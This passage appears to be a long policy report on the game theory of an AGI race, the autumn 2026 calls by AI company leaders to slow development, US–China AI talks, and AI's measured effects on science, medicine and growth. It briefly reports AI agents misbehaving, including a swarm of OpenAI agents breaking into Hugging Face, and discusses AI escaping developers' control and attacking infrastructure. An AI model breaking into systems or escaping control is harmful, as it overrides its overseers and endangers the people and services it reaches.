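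*Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. If it couldn't, racing alone would be less valuable. Dominance may require a large lead. On an imagined scale of AI capability, a country at level 30 might not dominate one at level 29, but it might dominate one at level 15. A lead that large would be hard to keep while rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might create such a lead, but it would also be more likely to escape everyone's control, and then no country would dominate.

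Restraint would also make safety work more useful. Much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and a developer that cannot risk stopping gains little from learning that its system is. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not by itself prevent deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a build-up of social disruptions or gradual disempowerment. Preventing those requires laws and agreements, which take time.

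The last step in this argument is the weakest. Two countries can both refrain from racing without sharing safety research or trusting each other more than before. In that case, joint restraint is still worth only 3, the same as racing alone, and a small change in either number determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In an early case for restraint, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that people who fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity should at least consider preventing it, instead of hurrying to build a safer one first. Writing in TIME in 2023, she compared AI developers to people on thin ice with a prize on the far side. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because another, who would be less careful, might sprint too.

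In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) concludes that the best choice for each individual could be to go slowly. Grace acknowledges that people find this hard to accept, because AI companies are going fast and say that they are racing. The companies' behaviour shows that they believe going fast is in their interest, but they could be wrong.

Holding back could be a side's best choice even if its rival is racing, whereas in a stag hunt it is best only if the rival holds back too. This depends on how much one more racer adds to the risk of doom. In the second row of Table 6, a side whose rival is already building should join in only if doing so raises that risk by less than 8.9 percentage points. In the model behind the table, that increase is zero, because only the first superintelligence matters and it is equally dangerous however many sides are racing. If competition makes everyone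 hurry, or the loser's AI can also cause doom, the increase could be large enough to make holding back the better choice.

### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. One of the seven researchers is Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it wins, while a state that pauses avoids this risk but develops more slowly. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

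Their formulas give the outcomes in Table 9 for a race in which the loser gets nothing. In the last column, one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both states choose the same policy.

Table 9: Stable outcomes in the moratorium model

| Cost of catastrophe | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, other state races |
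| 4 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For evenly matched states, a joint pause becomes stable when catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause whatever the other did. A clear lead can make a pause harder to sustain. If catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the state behind races because pausing would leave it with only a 12% chance of winning, while the leader is likely enough to win that it can be careful. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion".

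Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers the cost at which a joint pause between evenly matched states becomes stable from 1.6 to about 0.8.

These thresholds are low partly because, in the model, one state still ends up with perfectly safe superintelligence if both pause. For evenly matched states, a joint pause is worth 0.5 on average. If it instead left both with nothing, a joint pause would be stable only if catastrophe were at least about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, rather than 1.6 times. The model therefore supports a pause that leads to safe superintelligence more strongly than one that might never end.

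It also assumes that both states know the cost of catastrophe, although real governments act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried since 2023, citing polls, expert statements and the founding of government AI safety institutes. But a government can set up a safety institute without thinking that catastrophe would outweigh the gains from winning.

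*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that care only about profit. In its model, each company can advance at any speed up to 1 and can change speed or stop at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and preparation, rises at a steady speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk can grow with the distance above the threshold. To "pace" is to advance at speed g.

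Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Let λ be the effective risk of disaster per unit of time for companies that race. The result depends on the size of λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
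- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g is 0.9, the lines fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

None of these ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. When λ is low, both companies would rather race than pace together, which is a deadlock. In the middle range, both prefer pacing but will race if they expect the other to, as in a stag hunt. When λ is high, a leading company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The dilemma disappears because each company can see what the other is doing and respond at once, so speeding up gains a company little before its rival follows.

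Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies can hide new models for a time before releasing them. If the risk stays in the middle range however far the companies go, pacing now fails when the delay is too long, because a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before anyone notices. Both companies would still be better off pacing, so secrecy restores the dilemma. If λ is high enough, pacing works however long the delay is.

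The model probably overstates how much a slowdown would achieve, because it assumes that safety advances at the same speed even when AI development has stopped. Safety researchers may need more advanced systems to study. But the model also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the two companies. If the companies cared about that harm, they would have more reason to slow down.

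### How a stag hunt can still end in a race

Even if rivals are in a stag hunt, each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. In an illustration by Katzke and Futerman, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, a joint race is worth 1, and being the only one to hold back is worth 0. A side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the stag hunt of Table 2, the chance had to be above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

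That conclusion depends on the assumption that being left behind is only slightly worse than racing. In the second row of Table 6, where losing is as bad as winning is good, a side needs at least 44% confidence that its rival will hold back. If losing were as bad as doom, it would need 80%. The penalty for losing greatly affects how much trust the players need, but not whether the game is a stag hunt.

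The rivals may also disagree about the risk, in which case one optimistic government can be enough to start the race. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that one government puts the chance of doom at 20% and the other at 5%. The more optimistic government will build whatever its rival does. The other would prefer that neither built, but it will build too if it knows what its rival believes.

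The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will judge the risk to be below the threshold. If each of five developers independently had a 90% chance of judging it to be above the threshold, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%. Developers may also underestimate the risk from their own work. A developer's decision to break an agreement depends on p, the risk from its own AI, and several leaders of AI companies believe that they are safer than their competitors.

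Not everyone thinks that doom is much worse than winning is good, either. A leader who wants only to live longer and accepts Bostrom's figures would have a threshold of 97%, as in Bostrom's comparison of launching now with never launching. If this leader would receive the same treatments after a rival's victory, the game is a deadlock at any risk below 97%, because even a race would be better for them than nobody building.

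People who care about the distant future could also put a very high value on winning if they think the winner's values would shape everything that follows. But they would lose much less from a rival's victory if the rival shared most of their values. Few politicians reason this way or think about life extension when they make AI policy. They might start once they take superintelligence seriously enough to worry about extinction.

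### Where the models disagree

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a short essay, makes the clearest opposing case. It argues that problems such as overfishing start as prisoner's dilemmas and become stag hunts over time. Boats go out every season, so fishing crews can punish those who take too much. Everyone can see the catch shrinking, and an empty sea is worth nothing to anybody. AGI may offer no such chances to learn. The first to build it could keep the advantage permanently, and rivals can't easily see how far ahead a competitor is or how careless it has been. A country that loses also has no means of retaliation like a nuclear second strike.

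The essay concedes that the game becomes more like a stag hunt if a side that races is likely to lose control of its AI. But this helps only if the players know about that risk. Players who believe they can race and win will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they are right.

So the two camps agree on much of the logic but disagree about the inputs, including how large p is compared with the value of winning and whether each extra competitor adds danger. Joining a race that has already begun seems to have almost no downside if extra competitors add no danger, but staying out may still be better if they do. Time also matters, because a player who can detect cheating and respond before falling too far behind has much less reason to cheat first.

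The models also differ in their assumptions about the rival. Tan's model of the suicide region predicts a race largely because it takes the rival's acceleration as given. In the models where restraint can succeed, each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, arguing that no rival's choice is that certain.

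In the threshold model, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, while in the RAND and moratorium models somebody still builds it, but more safely. Players find it easier to wait if they expect to get most of the benefits later, so these last two models support an agreement to build AGI slowly much better than an agreement never to build it.

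## The case for slowing down together, and the attempt of autumn 2026

Many people who want AGI but fear a race to it favor building it more slowly and by agreement. The heads of several leading AI companies publicly took this position in September 2026, after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. By early December, six companies had signed a safety accord with the American president, and the United States and China had opened talks on AI. Nothing agreed so far limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

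### Why slow down now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that developers should improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He came to this view because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to prevent the failures of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches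 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause, except that Amodei would slow down before AGI is finished. Amodei's argument about technical research is good, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 for work that didn't require better models, such as writing laws, training inspectors and working out how to check on one another.

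A two-year delay would need to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly to be worthwhile. By the hand calculation based on current death rates, people now alive would gain from the delay if it lowered a 10% risk to about 8.6%. The reduction needed is probably even smaller, because companies could keep selling their existing models, so the world would not lose two full years of benefits.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, made a more general case six months earlier in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safe development depends on being able to make more capable systems safe, judge how dangerous the next step is, and hold back when safety requires it. Holding back matters, he says, because safety research takes time, even if AIs do most of it. He also argues that anyone who rejects restraint in all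 circumstances must either deny that continuing development could realistically destroy humanity or accept that, if it would, "our plan is to die".

Carlsmith most strongly recommends having the option of restraint, which he calls "building the brakes". A developer who puts the risk at 1% today can agree, since that estimate may rise.

He is much less confident that restraint would work between countries. Governments can track the chips that AI needs, because they come from a specific supply chain, but they can't easily see researchers improving algorithms. Suppose an agreement stops everyone from using enough chips to train a dangerous system, but misses secret data centres a tenth of that size. If better algorithms halve the computing needed each year, and the owners of those data centres have the algorithms, they could train the same system after about 3.3 years, so the agreement would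 delay the system only for a limited time.

### Three steps and a race to the top

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
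3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that these "embedded evaluators" would have desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

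Evaluators make it easier to catch cheating companies, but they don't make cheating less profitable. Better detection could be enough to stop a race in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone must also punish cheating. With the payoffs in Table 1, any penalty above 2 for building would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Evaluators could supply the evidence for imposing that penalty.

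Amodei acts alone because he expects others to follow, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that responsible practices attract talented staff. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

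This adds something to the earlier calculation of when a careful company should compete. Company A, whose AGI would have a risk a of catastrophe, made the world safer only if w(b − a) was greater than h, where w was its chance of winning, b its rival's risk and h the risk added by haste. If A's example also lowers the rival's risk by s, the condition becomes

w(b − a) + (1 − w)s > h.

If a is 10%, b is 15% and A has a one-in-five chance of winning, A reduces the overall risk by competing only if the added haste raises that risk by less than one percentage point. If A's example also lowers its rival's risk by two points, that limit rises to 2.6 points. A company that will probably lose can therefore still do good by competing, provided that its rivals copy its caution more than its speed.

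Amodei acknowledges that other companies may copy both Anthropic's safety standards and its speed. Leading the field gives Anthropic more influence, but it also makes the field move faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top on safety, and so draws others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety gained doesn't justify the added speed.

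### What the other companies endorsed

OpenAI matched Amodei's promise of evaluators the day he published it. Altman wrote that he agreed about the need to "pace the frontier" and called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused the training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. OpenAI had therefore done more than make a promise, but it was dealing with misbehaviour by its own agents and might have paused whatever Amodei wrote.

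Musk endorsed the essay, writing "Dario is right," and shared an interview from July in which he proposed that competitors examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his proposal for an industry standards body, as Sharma reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). That body would test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and did not want a handful of organisations to control it.

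All these leaders accepted that safety needed more attention, but none of the specific proposals they endorsed set a limit on how fast companies could develop AI. Testing before release can delay a product, but the company can train its next model in the meantime. Altman's promise gave outsiders a better view of OpenAI's part in the race but did not oblige the company to stop competing.

Neither of the governments whose agreement Amodei most needed wanted to slow down. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American calls for restraint as "fear-mongering". These responses show that neither government would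 slow down at its rival's suggestion. They are weaker evidence of whether each would slow down if it could be sure the other would too, because neither had received such an offer.

### The US–China dialogue

On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York and agreed to start a dialogue on AI. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) lists both among the results of the visit. The American government calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence".

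After the summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, since it was ahead of China, it would not open up its technology (Jamaica Gleaner, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026).

The incident channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use in a crisis. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several specialists on how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one government to alert the other if an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it to each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in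 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A working channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. Without one, if an American AI agent escaped its developers' control and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate strike. News of such incidents could also persuade both governments that AGI is more dangerous than they thought, making it less attractive to win the race. But the channel doesn't reduce what a country can gain by racing, or help either side see how fast the other is moving. It might even make racing slightly more attractive by reducing one of its dangers.

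Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be about as much as the present relationship allows. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has a reason to keep trying.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, who then led NVIDIA. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out the four layers of checks that each company promised:

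1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, among other dangers.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the whole system and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

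Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out, nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common auditor or testing method. Companies can therefore choose different auditors, who may apply different standards. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a rival may never learn whether the company is holding back.

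The Accord makes it a little easier for companies to be careful, because paying for audits is less of a disadvantage if competitors pay for them too. It also commits its signatories to meet regularly about safety standards, and says that governments might later turn its measures into law. But it doesn't prohibit a company from training its next model faster, and a company that breaks its terms risks only its reputation.

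At the signing, Trump again said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and added that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). If the other signatories believed him, his remarks gave them a stronger reason to race, because a developer that holds back alone has more to lose when a runner-up can expect less.

### November: Shenzhen and the courts

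Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods could make AGI safer however fast it is developed, and neither side would have to give up its competitive position.

Six days later, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

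Bessent reported the most definite result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to keep competing regardless. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could honour it and still build AGI as fast as possible. During the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

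The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

A lawsuit aims to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. The companies and governments have not agreed to such a halt.

A court order would bind all five companies, so none would lose ground to the other four by obeying it, but it would not bind a company in China. If plaintiffs in such lawsuits used a chief executive's public warnings as evidence against the company, other executives would also have a reason not to voice their own.

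### Five principles and a six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his essay, in which he asks for legislation. His outline has five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) describes in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies must assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
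2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or approved auditors test the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies must give independent evaluators employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit.** After a large advance in capability, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
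5. **Pacing.** A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

The speed limit is meant for full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. A waiting period slows fast development much more than slow development. If each new model takes six months to build with the help of the last, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about nine months. If an AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would reduce the number of generations from 52 a year to fewer than four. Anthropic is testing a wait of only 14 days on its own models, which would allow about 17 generations a year.

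Under the rule, companies could still do research with their older models during the wait, and they might avoid the wait altogether by making many small advances instead of one large one. Even so, the power to stop training would change the incentives far more than the Accord does, because it would bind every American competitor equally.

Anthropic also slowed down on its own. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if still not satisfied. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

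The delay shows that a leading developer can give up some time without an agreement, but not that rivals will do the same. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 that month. Anthropic had also dropped its earlier promise to keep risks low whatever its competitors did, so nothing obliges it to wait again.

Amodei still rejects stopping, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

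These reasons differ considerably in strength. The fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to stop alone, but it is not a reason to reject a halt that includes them. The benefits count heavily against a permanent ban but much less against a pause of a few years. The remaining reason is the belief that safe development is possible, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he holds it or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

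### Who gains from a slowdown

Some people in the technology industry suspect that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for the most advanced developers favour those that can afford large legal teams, and let them keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off.

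The complaint about lawyers is fairly weak. The proposed rules cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, and any newcomer that reached the frontier would already have spent far more on chips than it would on compliance. But a general slowdown could help the leaders in another way, because if everybody slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead and has longer to profit from the lead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his call, so he had a financial interest in how investors received it.

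A proposal can benefit its author and still be right. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player gains if all of them hold back, and an agreement that benefited none of the companies probably wouldn't last.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Carlsmith, who shares some of it, is most concerned that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or cede an advantage to authoritarian governments. An agency with the power to block models can also decide who may build them. Amodei would let American states pass stricter safety laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by their negligence. More than one authority could then act against a dangerous model, but this would do little to stop a national regulator from favouring one company over another.

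### Export controls and the race with China

Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is not to squander the advantage they already have. To a Chinese official, this can look as if a competitor that intends to win is asking China to slow down.

Defenders of the controls reasonably reply that a leader with a long lead can be more cautious than one that feels a rival close behind. The chip supply also gives the United States something to bargain with, but it has to be willing to use it. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in September. The controls give China no reason to hold back if it would remain short of chips either way. A promise to relax them in return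 for verified limits on development might give it one, but would also reduce the lead that allows for caution.

The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, objects to putting democracies first. It argues that risks as large as those Amodei describes cannot be confined to one coalition, and proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would give more countries a stake in the rules, but it would also require the agreement of the American president, who had just rejected "globalist regulation". By contrast, companies and democratic governments can start on Amodei's first two steps without China.

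### Competition law

Governments normally forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, because such agreements tend to raise prices and protect weak firms. A pact between AI companies to train their models more slowly could look much like a cartel, so Amodei asked for government support, including antitrust exemptions. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation.

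Both can be right, because they are talking about different measures. A company can admit evaluators, publish its tests or postpone its own training without agreeing anything with a competitor, but a shared limit on speed might need an exemption from competition law. A law imposing the same limit would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with one another. Competition law is therefore an obstacle to a private deal and a further argument for Amodei's legislation.

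### Whether slowing down is enough

Politicians on the American left want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and said it could not wait until 2027.

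Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that it has "teeth". A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. The major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. This is an early warning for the whole plan, which relies on evaluators to check the rest of it.

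Carlsmith's analysis gives the critics some further support. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers take the next step once it is safe. A halt is easier to design and may be easier to supervise. Green-lighting requires an international body to judge whether each new system is safe, and that body may be unable to do so unless countries share algorithms they would rather keep secret.

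But if an agreement limited to red-lighting cannot hold for long, developers will need to have made progress on safety by the time it fails, and governments will need a way to decide what to allow next. Like a slowdown, a ban needs evaluators, incident reports and legal power over training. Congress could enact Amodei's principles first and use the same powers to stop development altogether if the tests went badly. But the tests might go badly only after a company had built something it could not control, which is the danger that worries Casar and Ansari.

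## What AI has delivered so far, and what that says about AGI

AI has transformed mathematics research within a year. Its measured effects on health, incomes and learning are much smaller, and some are negative. Both optimists and sceptics about AGI can find support in this record, because they disagree about whether progress in these other areas would stay slow once AI could do all cognitive work.

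### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis itself, not an easier statement that resembled it. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had also accepted the proof.

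The month before, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model attempted. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

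In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Only about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than a proof of a general rule. The share was about a quarter among the results people had found over the past decade.

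Almost none of this has reached anyone outside mathematics yet. One of OpenAI's results concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the world's computing. Doubling the size of two large square matrices makes multiplying them eight times as much work with the method taught in schools, compared with about 4.8 times as much with the new one. But Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice, because such a method can have overheads that outweigh the saving for any matrix people actually use.

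Mathematics can still eventually help patients. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* cites compressed sensing, a technique that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans, so patients spend less time in the scanner. Researchers worked out the mathematics in the mid-2000s, and in 2017 American regulators cleared the first scanners that used it. If this year's results take as long to become useful, they will not affect health until the late 2030s.

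### Other sciences

In most sciences, researchers cannot check an idea by running a program. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of this time on more research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that means doing the same work about 18% faster.

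These are the scientists' own estimates, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment is a reason to treat seven hours as a rough figure.

The survey is more informative about where research now gets stuck. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. AI helps them generate ideas and analyse data, but the ideas then wait for experiments, and somebody has to check the AI's output. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the tasks AI may not yet be good at still constrain discovery.

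Studies by two AI companies are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's study estimates current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, and that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. The figure of 16 is a forecast from a scenario about the future.

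### Medicine

The best-known trial of an AI-designed drug tested rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a protein to target and to design the drug that blocks it. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the randomised trial of 71 patients in China in *Nature Medicine*. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The groups were so small that the margins of error overlap, and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helped anyone live longer.

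Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered partly with machine learning, is further along in development. The drug company Takeda reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two large late-stage trials, but doctors already had several good treatments for psoriasis. These results are far short of the 95% drop in cancer deaths that Amodei predicts.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) compares the results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023 with the industry's usual success rates. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI-discovered drugs do better in phase 2, since a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% could plausibly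 give that result.

The phase 2 figure is relevant to Amodei's argument that trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. If AI produced drugs that worked much better, more of them would pass phase 2, and later trials could be smaller. So far, AI has designed molecules that are safe enough to test. Predicting which molecules will cure a disease requires knowing what causes it, which biologists often don't.

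### Growth and productivity

The American economy offers the most data, but much of it measures spending on AI rather than what AI achieves. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States as it is with one in which companies had not rushed to build data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. He concludes that the construction boom raised GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

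Furman's estimate leaves out any gain in productivity. Building the data centres would have raised GDP by the same 0.3% even if they had never run a useful program. He thinks AI has begun to make the economy slightly more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

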